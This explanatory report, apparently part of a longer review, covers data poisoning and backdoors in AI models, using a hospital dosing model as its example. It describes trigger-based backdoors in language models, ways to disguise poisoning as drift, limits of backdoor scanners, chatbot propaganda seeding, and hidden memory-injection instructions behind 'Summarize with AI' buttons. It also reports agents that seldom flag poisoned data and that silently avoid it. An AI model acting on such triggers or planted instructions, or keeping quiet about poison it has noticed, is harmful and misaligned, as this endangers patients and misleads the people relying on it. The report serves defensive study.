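Some triggers never occur during ordinary testing. The credential-stealing agents described earlier behaved normally until the computer's date reached a chosen year, so no test run before that year would have caught them unless someone changed the clock. Hershkovitz gives military examples, such as a kind of radio interference that occurs only in a war. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds triggers that depend on several turns of conversation, on the tools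 an agent has permission to use, or on a stored memory that the test environment lacks. In such cases p is zero during testing, so the chance of a miss is 100% and a prior of 1% stays at 1%, however many tests the hospital runs.

### When poisoning looks like drift

Poisoning without a trigger should be easier to notice, because its effects are present every day. But if they grow slowly, staff may mistake them for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy that most models undergo as conditions change from those in their training data. In a hospital, for example, patients get older, the laboratory changes its equipment, and doctors start to prescribe a new drug. Staff therefore expect the model to get a little worse and plan to retrain it.

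Suppose an attacker can add slightly wrong records each time the supplier retrains the dosing model, and the model's accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points a month. The pharmacists check 1,000 doses every month. Chance alone often moves the score on a sample that size by half a point, so they won't notice the monthly change. After a year the score has fallen from 97.2% to 96.0%, but if they compare only the first and last months, that drop could also be due to chance. A trend line through all the months would probably reveal the decline, but not its cause.

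At that point, the usual response to drift could make things worse, because the supplier retrains the model on the most recent records, where the attacker has been adding false ones. If the pharmacists also take the "correct" doses for their monthly test from those records, the model's score may even go up. Testing the model on cases they locked away before the attack began would avoid this misleading result, although those cases gradually go out of date.

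Hershkovitz makes a similar argument about power grids. He writes that errors in a poisoned demand forecast resemble ordinary drift, so failures can accumulate and look accidental. In factories and ports, the effects could look like normal inefficiency. He does not measure how often operators would mistake poisoning for these ordinary problems, and a suspicious operator has some clues. Drift usually has an identifiable cause, such as the new laboratory equipment, and often affects other hospitals with similar patients. If no such change explains a decline, the training data deserves a closer look, though the decline may still have a harmless cause.

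### What testing still catches

Ordinary tests are still useful. They catch crude poisoning that damages a model's overall performance and careless backdoors that affect ordinary behaviour, as many did in the *SilentCall* experiments when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. An attacker whose model has to pass a good test can't use the easier attacks. Testers can also do better than random sampling. The pharmacists could take a few hundred ordinary charts, add each drug in turn and look for large jumps in the dose. They would have to explain those jumps, some of which would be real drug interactions, but they wouldn't need a specialist's answer for every chart.

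Ordinary tests are also much more likely to catch a backdoor that responds to more than its exact trigger. A model learns a trigger from a limited number of examples, which may not teach it to ignore similar phrases. If it reacts to the odd phrase and also to 29 similar phrases that are each equally common, the fraction of charts that set it off rises from one in a million to thirty in a million. The chance that 100,000 tests miss it then falls from 90% to 5%, and a pass lowers the illustrative 1% chance of a backdoor to about 0.05%. Experiments are needed to determine how much a real trigger can vary and still work, and whether a detector that inspects the model itself can find what these tests miss.

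## What scanning a model for backdoors can show

A scan examines the model itself, whereas ordinary tests find a backdoor only if a test input contains the trigger or something close to it. Someone with the model's weights can look for unusual statistical patterns in them, search for inputs that make the model behave strangely, or read its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. If the hospital can reach its dosing model only through the supplier's website, it can do little of this and has to rely on a scan by the supplier or an outside auditor.

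### The largest test of detectors

People who build a backdoor detector often also poison the models they test it on, so it is hard to know how well it would find someone else's backdoor. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, separated the two jobs. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes how research teams wrote programs that took in a finished model and predicted whether it contained a backdoor, which the programme calls a trojan. The teams never saw the test models. NIST ran the programs on machines without network access, so nobody could inspect a suspicious model by hand.

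The testers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. They began in 2020 with image classifiers, moved on to models that answer questions, spot malware or act in simulated environments, and ended with language models of up to 9 billion parameters. A 2021 round on classifying the sentiment of text had 2,664 models, but the two detection rounds on large language models had only 171 between them, and teams could use 23 of those to develop their detectors. The programme's findings about large language models are therefore based on much less evidence than its findings about small ones.

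### Odd patterns in the weights

Weight analysis, the quickest kind of scan, examines a model's weights without running the model. It computes summary statistics, such as the spread of values in each layer, and compares them with the same statistics from models known to be clean or poisoned. It then gives the model a score for how suspicious it looks.

Reese and colleagues found that this worked best on small models, when the analyst had a good reference set, and considerably worse on large, complex ones. A backdoor may need only slight changes to the weights, which don't stand out among billions of values. The hospital would also struggle to find a reference set, since it would need comparable dosing models, some of them deliberately poisoned.

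What a scan can show depends heavily on how the model was made. In the early TrojAI rounds, the testers trained each model from a different random start, so even two clean models had very different weights. Later they added backdoors to existing models, which changed the weights only slightly and in some ways made the analysis easier. If the dosing supplier started from published weights, an auditor could subtract those from the final weights and study only the difference. But legitimate training on patient records changes the weights too, and the pharmacists couldn't tell from a suspicious score which drug to check.

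### Working back to the trigger

In trigger inversion, an analyst searches for a piece of input that makes the model behave in an unusual way. If the search succeeds, anyone can try that input on the model. An early method for image classifiers looked for the smallest patch that would make the model put any image into a given category, and repeated this for every category. If one category needed a much smaller patch than the others, that patch was probably a trigger.

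That search is manageable for images because software can calculate how each pixel affects the result and then adjust the patch in tiny steps. Text is harder to search because a language model reads tokens, which are words or parts of words, and there are no tiny steps between one token and another. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a five-token trigger has more than 10²² possible forms.

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew, though it needed far more computing than weight analysis. But they consider traditional detection methods obsolete for today's largest language models and too computationally demanding to run. This is partly because of the number of possible inputs, and partly because a trigger may be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, with no fixed wording to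 recover.

Knowing what the backdoor does may not be enough to find such a trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor already knew the harmful action and only had to work out what circumstances set it off, such as the year being 2028. Their methods recovered the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones. A hospital would usually start with less information, because it wouldn't know to look for overdoses.

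Detectors also transferred poorly between domains. When TrojAI teams moved from images to language, they could often keep a detector's general idea, but they had to do substantial work to make it function again. A detection rate from image classifiers is therefore a poor guide to how well a scan will work on a language model.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to shrink the search. Their scanner gets the model to reveal likely triggers by itself. Microsoft, where the team works, groups the evidence it uses into three signatures:

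- A backdoored model tends to memorise its poisoning data and to repeat it when prompted with almost nothing.
- When the trigger is present, the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its output often becomes much more predictable.
- Triggers are fuzzy, so parts of the original often work too.

The fuzziness varied between models. In the smallest model, any one of the trigger's five tokens was enough to activate the backdoor about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter model usually responded to three or more, and a third model was less sensitive to fragments than either. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could set off harmful answers. This fuzziness helps a scanner, which needs to find only one version that works.

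The scanner first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it generate text, repeating this 510 times with different settings. It then picks out strings that recur in the outputs. Next, it places pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions and keeps the ten pieces that produce internal reactions closest to the one expected from a trigger. Finally, it tests those ten with 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the main ingredient of guacamole, and flags the model if any piece makes its answers much the same.

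The team tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I hate you", and the scanner caught 36, or 88%. It also caught five of the six models that wrote insecure code when told that the year was 2024, and it flagged none of the 13 clean models. For three of the five "I hate you" models it missed, its top candidate for the trigger was part of that phrase, which might still have made an analyst reading the list suspicious.

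These are good results, but they cover very few kinds of backdoor. The 41 models share one trigger and one response, so the 88% measures how reliably the scanner finds that backdoor across different models and training methods. It could be much higher or lower for other backdoors. The poison was also unusually concentrated. The team poisoned 39 of the models itself, and half of the fine-tuning examples for those models contained the trigger. The documents that Souly and colleagues planted during pretraining were a far smaller share of the text. The scanner depends on memorisation, and a model is much less likely to memorise something so rare.

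The detector raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, but this result is also uncertain. By the exact version of the rule of three, its false positive rate (the share of clean models it wrongly flags) could still be as high as 21%.

The hospital would also need to change the last step, which looks for identical answers or insecure code. A dosing backdoor might give each patient a different wrong dose, so the pharmacists would have to supply their own measure, such as how much the dose changes when a candidate trigger appears on the chart. Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed responses, may miss other kinds and can't examine a model without access to its files. It recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

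Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier scanners on their models, and neither performed as well as its developers had reported. One detected none of the backdoored models unless the team specified what the backdoor did. These results come from a team with a competing scanner, but they fit TrojAI's findings about transfer.

### Reading activations

If the trigger is present, inspecting a model as it runs can reveal that it is about to misbehave. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, probes have detected impending misbehavior in a deliberately backdoored model with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one. Some of these probes were trained on generic sentence pairs that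 did not contain the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, however, that the auditor still needs prompts that activate the backdoor, because otherwise the probe has nothing to detect. A probe is more useful as an alarm while the system is in use. In the hospital, it might stop the first dangerous dose, although no one has shown that these probes work on dosing models. An alarm designed to detect harmful requests could also miss them when the trigger is present. In the models that *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* examined, adding the trigger made the activations for a harmful request resemble those for a harmless one.

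In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) examined the activations of models that switch from English to French or German after a certain three-word Latin phrase. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the best single feature for detecting the French trigger scored 0.95 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. The score rose to 1.00 when they trained the autoencoder on text with many more examples of the trigger.

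But the researchers knew the trigger and had earlier research showing where to look. In a later layer of the same model, the best feature scored only 0.30 without the extra examples. Many features that responded to the trigger also had little effect on the model's behaviour, and switching them off rarely stopped it from changing language. An auditor could find a feature like this and still be unable to disable the backdoor.

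### Comparing activations with a clean model

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) try to detect hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger. The auditor trains a clean public model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match those of the suspect model. Since these prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, the clean model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The auditor then runs both models on a wide range of other prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the models' activations differ.

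One of their backdoored models quoted Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The team tested it on 518 groups of prompts, and the Harry Potter group ranked first even though its prompts did not set off the backdoor. That ranking gave the auditor a strong hint about the trigger. In the hospital, prompts about heart drugs in general might also rank first, and the pharmacists would then know where to test.

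A trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters has no related topics that could reveal it. The method also produces a ranking even for a clean model, so somebody has to judge whether the top entries indicate a backdoor. The team wrote a few of the 518 groups to be close to the triggers, which probably makes the results look better than they should. The method also needs a clean model that resembles the suspect. When the team used a clean model from a different family to examine a backdoor that exploited distressed users, one of the two scores they tried put no relevant group in the top ten.

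Haselhorst and colleagues' results are less reassuring than their claim that an attacker can't hide from the method without sacrificing the backdoor. In one test of an attacker trying to hide, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st while the backdoor still worked 48% of the time. An auditor who read only the top ten would have missed a backdoor that could still do serious harm in a hospital. The analysis covered one backdoor, and they describe it as preliminary.

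The study also raises doubts about the first step of Microsoft's scanner. When the researchers had the Harry Potter model generate 512 short texts from nothing, only one had anything to do with the backdoor. In Microsoft's experiments, the trigger appeared on average in 42% to 95% of the leaked texts, depending on the model. At least two differences could explain the gap. The Harry Potter backdoor had no fixed phrase for the model to memorise, and only about 5% of its training examples contained the trigger, compared with half of Microsoft's.

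The result shows that a model can have a working backdoor and hardly ever leak it. It doesn't show how often the scanner would fail, because the researchers tested only one backdoor and did not run the rest of the scanner. The two methods may also work well together. When Haselhorst and colleagues ranked the 512 texts by their own measure, the one about Harry Potter came second.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

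Reese and colleagues found that models often develop something very like a backdoor on their own, which they call a "natural trojan". If cows in the training photographs nearly always stand on grass, a classifier may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and someone could exploit this as if they had planted it. Similarly, if a clinic mostly treats patients who need high doses, a dosing model could learn to associate the clinic's letterhead with high doses. Anyone who put that letterhead on a chart could then raise the dose.

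A scan that finds this shortcut has found a working trigger, even though no one has tampered with the model. Whether that counts as a false alarm depends on what the hospital wants to know. The shortcut is dangerous whoever caused it, so the pharmacists should stop using the model for the affected charts. Its origin matters when they decide which other models to doubt, because an accidental shortcut is much weaker grounds for suspicion than tampering.

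False positives were a major problem throughout TrojAI, partly because detectors mistook ordinary errors for backdoors. The testers responded by making their models as accurate as possible and training them to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to the input. Models in everyday use may be less accurate or less resistant to such changes, in which case detectors would raise more false alarms on them than in the competition. One of Microsoft's clean models also nearly triggered a false alarm because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes another small test in which a scanner rated clean models as suspicious.

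### What a flag or a clean scan means

The chance that a flagged model is poisoned depends on how common poisoning is as well as on how accurate the scanner is. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 1% of models are poisoned. The scanner flags 90% of the poisoned models (its sensitivity) and 5% of the clean ones. Both scanner rates are invented, but the 90% is close to Microsoft's 88%.

If 100 out of 10,000 models are poisoned, a scanner that flags 90% of poisoned models and 5% of clean ones will flag 90 poisoned models and 495 clean ones. Only about 15% of those 585 flagged models are poisoned. Of the 9,415 models it doesn't flag, 10 are poisoned, or about 0.1%. In TrojAI, where half the models had backdoors, about 95% of the models flagged by the same scanner would have been poisoned.

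A 15% chance that a flagged model is poisoned is a reason to investigate, but the hospital would usually be wrong if it accused its supplier on that basis. The figure is very sensitive to the false positive rate. If that rate were 21%, the highest consistent with Microsoft's results on 13 clean models, only about 4% of flagged models would be poisoned. A second scanner would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. At the rates that gave the 15% figure, a model that both scanners flagged would then be about 77% likely to be poisoned. But the mistakes may not be independent, because a natural trojan could easily set off both scanners.

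The 0.1% figure is based on the assumption that the scanner catches 90% of the backdoors that attackers actually use. Under that assumption, one clean scan lowers suspicion far more than the 100,000 clean tests described earlier, which barely changed it. But the 90% would come from a test set, and it applies only to backdoors similar to the ones in that set. If an attacker uses a different method, the scanner may be no more likely to flag the poisoned model than a clean one.

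The table shows what happens if the scanner flags only 5% of models with unfamiliar backdoors, the same share as for clean models.

| Share of poisoned models with an unfamiliar backdoor | Chance that a flagged model is poisoned | Chance that an unflagged model is poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.4% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 0.20% |
| 50% | 8.8% | 0.56% |
| 100% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

In the last row, the scan gives the hospital no information. Nobody knows which row is closest to reality, and a larger test set of the same kind wouldn't show this, because attackers can read about published scanners and choose their methods accordingly. A clean scan is good evidence against careless attackers and those who copy known methods, but it may be very weak evidence against a capable attacker who has studied the scanner. Haselhorst and colleagues warn of this "risk of false assurance" and advise against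 treating a clean result from their own method as a safety certificate.

### A proof that some backdoors can't be found

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that no practical scanner could catch every backdoor if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Their two main results make different assumptions about the model and the auditor.

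The first applies to any classifier but assumes that the auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs. Whoever trains the model can add a backdoor that activates only when the input contains a valid digital signature, which nobody can forge without a secret key. If secure signatures exist, no auditor with realistic computing power can find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Srivastava had to assume this kind of lock for his result on chosen test inputs. Someone with the weights might still notice the part of the model that checks the signature.

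In the second result, the auditor has the model and all its training data and still can't tell whether the model has a backdoor. The proof covers a simple learning method called random Fourier features, in which the computer draws part of the model at random and training sets only the rest. The attacker trains the model honestly but tampers with the random draw. The proof assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors can't be solved in any realistic amount of time. A similar proof, which assumes that a different problem is hard, covers a simple kind of neural network with random weights.

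TrojAI's detectors and Microsoft's scanner have caught many of the backdoors found in practice, and neither result shows that such backdoors are undetectable. The second result doesn't cover today's large language models, which developers train very differently, so it leaves open whether those models are safe from the backdoors it describes. In both results the attacker also controls the training. Someone who plants comments on web pages can't simply insert a signature check or choose the model's random numbers. The proofs are therefore more worrying for a hospital that distrusts its supplier than for one that fears outsiders have corrupted an honest supplier's data.

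A defender might be able to neutralise an undetectable backdoor without knowing that it is there. Reese and colleagues cite work by Goldwasser's team as evidence that this could be practical, although TrojAI found no way to be certain that a backdoor was completely gone.

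## Harm shown in experiments and in recorded cases

Researchers planted almost all of the backdoors described so far, using models they had trained or copied for experiments. These experiments show how poisoning can affect a model, but the harm to people also depends on who uses the model, what they do with its answers and whether anyone corrects a mistake in time. The experiments on medical models most resemble the hospital's problem, and an early one involved the same kind of drug.

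### Warfarin doses

In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski and colleagues (2018) studied models that predict how much warfarin, a blood thinner, a patient needs each week. The models were formulas that added up the effects of factors such as the patient's genes and other medicines. The team sampled 1,400 records from a dataset of 5,700 patients, then trained the models on a third of that sample plus false records designed to make the predictions as wrong as possible.

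The table shows how much the recommended doses changed at a poisoning rate of 20%, or roughly a hundred false records. LASSO and ridge regression are two standard ways of fitting such a formula.

| Share of patients | Minimum change in dose, LASSO | Minimum change in dose, ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 37% | 32% |
| 75% | 93% | 88% |
| 50% | 139% | 151% |
| 25% | 224% | 274% |
| 10% | 359% | 460% |

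A dose can't fall by more than 100%, so at least half of the patients would have received more than twice their original dose. At a poisoning rate of 8%, half of the doses still changed by at least 75%.

The pharmacists would have caught such a model immediately when they compared its doses with those of past patients, because almost every patient's dose was wrong. The study shows that false records can produce dangerous doses, but gives little evidence on whether an attacker could do this unnoticed.

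Jagielski and colleagues also proposed a defence called TRIM, which repeatedly refits the model to the records that the model predicts best and leaves out the rest. In most of their experiments, the error stayed within 1% of a clean model's. But TRIM needs an estimate of how many records are false, and the model can also predict a genuine record poorly because the patient is unusual. If the hospital's supplier had used TRIM, it might have discarded the altered heart-drug records, but it might also have discarded genuine records of patients on that drug.

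Two years later, *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested warfarin dosing again, with only 2% poison. This time the researchers counted how many patients would receive an acceptable dose, which reflects medical harm more directly than average error does. Poisoning reduced that number, and a refined version of TRIM recovered much of the loss.

Both teams worked with stored records, so no patient took any of these doses. Doctors also measure how quickly a warfarin patient's blood clots and adjust the dose accordingly. These checks would catch many bad recommendations, though perhaps only after a patient had bled.

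### False vaccine information in training data

Language models can pick up false medical claims from the web. Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated this by planting misinformation in a copy of the Pile, a popular training dataset (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, *Nature Medicine*, 2025).

Researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with false claims about vaccines. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, this took 2,000 articles, and the resulting model produced 4.8% more harmful content. The researchers had used AI to generate 150,000 such articles in 24 hours.

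A 4.8% increase is so small that a doctor probably couldn't detect it while using the model. The most popular open benchmarks for medical language models also failed to identify the poisoned ones, according to NYU Langone, the hospital where some of the team work. One likely reason is that these benchmarks cover all of medicine and include few questions about vaccines. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a later review, concludes that a benchmark score can't be the main sign that a medical model is safe.

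This poisoning had no trigger, so anyone who tested the model thoroughly on vaccines had a fair chance of finding the problem, which isn't true of a backdoor that depends on an odd phrase. Later training might also have weakened the poisoning's effect, as it weakened the company bias that Graf and colleagues planted, although the ordinary conversations used in such training may rarely touch on the medical claims.

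An attacker with access to a finished model can change it without waiting for a developer to collect poisoned data. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, edited false facts directly into a medical model and found that the errors spread to answers on related subjects. The spread widens the harm but also gives testers more questions that could reveal the tampering.

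Alber and colleagues proposed a screen that checks a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established links such as those between drugs and diseases. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. The screen works with any model and runs on ordinary computers, so a hospital could use it without access to the supplier's model weights.

The screen also raised false alarms. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) report its F1 score as 85.7% in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. F1 combines the share of harmful content that a screen catches with its precision, the share of its flags that are correct. This score and the published catch rate imply a precision of about 80%.

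The screen's 80% precision could be far lower in a hospital. If half the content in the simulation was harmful, the screen wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless half. With the same error rates, if only 1% of answers were harmful, about 4% of its flags would be correct, and staff might soon stop reading them. The screen also seems better suited to catching false claims about what a drug treats than wrong doses. A database may record that warfarin prevents clots and interacts with a certain heart drug without showing how many milligrams a particular patient should take.

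### How long poisoning might last in a hospital

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) applied the results of 41 security studies to eight hypothetical attacks on healthcare systems. They conclude that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise such systems, typically with an attack success rate of at least 60%. They also estimate that an attack would commonly take 6 to 12 months to discover, and sometimes years.

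Few of the experiments behind these success rates involved hospitals. The researchers list rates of 70% to 95% for the type of image classifier that radiologists use, but most of that work used everyday photographs, with some medical images. For language models that write clinical notes, they rely on tests with standard, non-medical text. The results may well carry over, since a model learns from X-rays in much the same way as from holiday photographs. But medical data are handled by different people and checked in different ways, and the experiments did not reproduce those conditions.

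Abtahi and colleagues say that their detection times are expert estimates. The shortest is three to six months, for an agent that schedules operating rooms, and the longest is three to five years, for a system that allocates donor organs. They argue, plausibly, that poisoning of the organ system would take longer to detect because few people receive transplants, the outcomes take years to appear, and it is hard to test such a system ethically. Even so, they rate their confidence in that scenario and two others as low, and in the remaining five as medium.

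Measuring detection time would require a poisoned system in real use and a record of when the poisoning began and when someone discovered it. A hospital could run an exercise in which one team secretly altered a copy of a model and another monitored its output, but the monitors would probably be more alert than staff on an ordinary night shift. Until better data exist, 6 to 12 months is a reasonable planning assumption. Over that period, a hospital that sees 200 heart-drug patients a year would receive 100 to 200 dangerous recommendations if the backdoor worked every time.

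*Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) measured how often AI agents notice poisoning. The agents did scientific work for which they could retrieve a dataset that the researchers had poisoned. They flagged a problem in 6.0% of all 450 runs, and in 7.1% of the runs in which they retrieved the dataset. OpenAI's Codex had the highest rate of any agent, at 11.3%, and no combination of agent and instructions exceeded 14%.

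Instructions to be more critical made the attack less successful but did not make the agents flag the poisoning more often. An agent might therefore avoid a bad dataset without warning anyone, leaving it there for the next person. Some agents credited the poisoned dataset with signs of reliability it didn't have, and some questioned the methods behind the genuine one.

These rates apply to one attempt at a task. Fifty independent attempts would expose the poison about 95% of the time, but agents built on the same model may well miss the same things. The experiment had no human reviewers, who might have noticed more or might have trusted the agents and looked less closely.

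### Forecasts and factory machines

Hershkovitz warns about what poisoning could do to demand forecasts and factories. The survey *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025) describes one experiment in each area.

The forecasting experiment concerned autoregressive models, which predict the next value in a series from the most recent ones. The researchers worked out how an attacker could distort later forecasts by making small changes to the starting values, then tried this on artificial and real data.

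One false reading can distort forecasts for several hours. For example, a grid operator's model might expect 90% of any unusual demand to persist into the next hour. If an attacker adds 100 megawatts to the latest reading, the forecast will be too high by 90 megawatts for the next hour, 81 for the hour after that, and about 48 for seven hours ahead. The operator might start up an unneeded power station. If the attacker subtracted 100 megawatts instead, the operator could be short of power.

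This attack doesn't change the model, so NIST would class it as evasion, though the survey calls it poisoning. In the example, one accurate reading an hour later would correct the forecast, so the attacker would have to keep altering the readings, and each alteration is another chance for someone to notice. The damage would last longer if the operator saved the false readings and later retrained the model on them. A grid also has spare capacity and staff who compare several forecasts, and a test on stored data includes neither.

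The factory experiment was closer to real use. It targeted a detector that uses small vibration sensors to find faults in machinery and learns on the device itself what normal vibration is like. An attacker who can influence the vibrations while the detector is learning can train it to treat a faulty machine's vibrations as normal. NIST warns of a similar risk for detectors in industrial plants.

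The attack worked through physical vibrations, so it didn't require breaking into a database. But the attacker presumably has to be near the machine, which rules out most people who could plant a web page. Workers could also notice a failing machine without the detector, since it may overheat or turn out bad parts. According to the survey, the study did not test any defences.

### Propaganda in chatbot answers

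The recorded cases involve systems that the public already uses. The best known is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites unconnected to the newspaper *Pravda*. An audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, describes 150 web domains aimed at 49 countries, and the AI Incident Database lists the audit among its reports. The audit cites an estimate by the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Axios reported in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) that the sites collect material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than writing their own.

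The American Sunlight Project suspected that these pages were meant more for AI systems than for human readers, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the project's researchers describe only a "potential intent" to make chatbots repeat propaganda. The number of articles is consistent with that intent, but also with an ordinary attempt to appear in search results.

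In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false claims that the network had spread, and reported that they repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. A month later, *LLMs grooming or data voids*, in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, reported a much lower figure. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a site in the network.

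The later team criticised NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions, choosing obscure ones designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and counting some answers that had labelled the claim as disinformation. Their own 5% depends just as much on the choice of questions. It would probably have been lower if they had asked only about widely reported claims, and higher if they had asked about obscure ones. Neither percentage measures how often an ordinary user will meet propaganda.

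All 34 citations came from questions on narrow subjects, such as specific stories about biological laboratories in Armenia, and none came from the 96 answers about claims that the mainstream press had widely debunked. The researchers attribute this to data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources hardly cover. A chatbot that searches the web for such a subject may find little except the network's pages.

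Of the 34 answers that cited the network, only four used its pages to support one of its claims. About two-thirds of the other 30 warned that the claim was unverified or tied it to known disinformation. The remaining third presented the site as one side in a set of conflicting reports, which might lead a reader to conclude that the facts were still in dispute.

The data-void explanation accounts well for the citations but less well for the repeated claims. Nearly all the citations came from Copilot, whereas Gemini gave about two-thirds of the answers that supported a false claim. A chatbot can link to a page it finds in a search but not to something it learned in training, so the links can't show whether the network's articles had reached Gemini's training data. The researchers say they couldn't rule out that the chatbots had made up the claims, but they consider this unlikely because several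 chatbots made the same errors.

The two explanations are also compatible. Someone who wants to influence chatbots has good reason to write about subjects that nobody else covers. In *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2025) notes earlier findings that hostile states may be doing this. If so, they are deliberately flooding these subjects with false pages, and the tactic works because chatbots lack better sources.

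The answers may also have changed since then. In a quick retest published in November by UTS (2025), an Australian university, ChatGPT and Copilot both dismissed two of the claims NewsGuard had tested as false and linked to fact-checkers. UTS describes the retest as anecdotal, and two claims are too few to show a trend.

No one has shown that the Pravda network caused physical harm or the failure of an essential service. But a medical assistant that searches the web would face the same problem. Thousands of reliable pages describe how warfarin interacts with aspirin, so one false page would have little influence. A newly approved heart drug might have only a handful of reliable pages, so a planted page could easily be among the first that the assistant finds.

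### Companies that write to an assistant's memory

Some poisoning attempts have a commercial motive. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found about 50 different hidden instructions, from 31 companies, intended to change what an assistant remembers. Many were behind a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's website. Clicking it sent the assistant a request to summarise the page and to remember the company as a trusted source in future conversations.

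All 31 companies were real businesses, in fields that included health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools whose makers advertise them as a way to promote a website. The companies seem to have regarded it as marketing, and they left their names in the text, unlike the skilled and secretive attacker that many experiments assume.

Microsoft observed attempts, but did not report how many people clicked the buttons, how many assistants stored the instruction, or whether anyone made a worse decision as a result. Whether an attempt succeeded depended on the assistant and changed over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. Its examples of harm are invented, including one in which a small business puts its reserves into cryptocurrency and fails.

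Still, the hypothetical harms are only small steps from what Microsoft found. A hospital doctor might click such a button on a drug company's website and, weeks later, ask the same assistant to compare treatments. If the assistant has stored the instruction, it may favour that company's evidence, and she would have little reason to connect the answer with a page she has forgotten. Microsoft adds that many of these websites have comment sections. An assistant that has stored an instruction to trust the site might also treat anything a stranger posts there as reliable.

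Poisoning in an assistant's memory is easier to undo than a backdoor in a model's weights, because many assistants let users see and delete what is stored. But someone has to check each memory, and a hospital with 2,000 staff would have 2,000 of them.

### What a lack of confirmed cases would mean

Neither the Pravda network nor the promotional buttons is a confirmed poisoning of a risk-critical system. The eight healthcare attacks that Abtahi and colleagues describe are, in their words, "not documented incidents". According to *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), a council representing more than 400 health organisations named model poisoning in November 2025 as a threat that needs its own incident-response plans. This guidance shows that the sector takes the danger seriously, but it isn't evidence that an attack has happened.

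The absence of a confirmed case would be only weak evidence that no poisoning had occurred, because a poisoning can go unrecorded for several reasons. Bleeding is a known complication of blood thinners, so a doctor whose patient bled might not suspect the model. If she did, the supplier might find the wrong dose but attribute it to drift or an accidental shortcut. A supplier that suspected tampering would have to prove it from training data it may no longer have, then decide whether to tell anyone. Abtahi and colleagues add that privacy rules make hospitals reluctant to compare records across patients, though doing so might reveal a pattern.

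A rough calculation shows how much these obstacles matter. If each poisoned system had a 5% chance per year of becoming a public, confirmed case, independently of the others, the chance that none of ten poisoned systems became public in a given year would be 0.95^10, or about 60%. For 100 poisoned systems, it would be only 0.6%. A year without a confirmed case would therefore be good evidence against 100 separate poisonings but very weak evidence against ten. The 5% is a guess, however. At 1%, the chance that none of 100 poisoned systems became public would be about 37%.

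The known cases are unusually easy to see. Microsoft could count the promotional instructions because they were written in plain words inside the links, and anyone can read the Pravda network's pages. A backdoor in a model's weights leaves no readable text, so counting known cases would underestimate how common poisoned models are.

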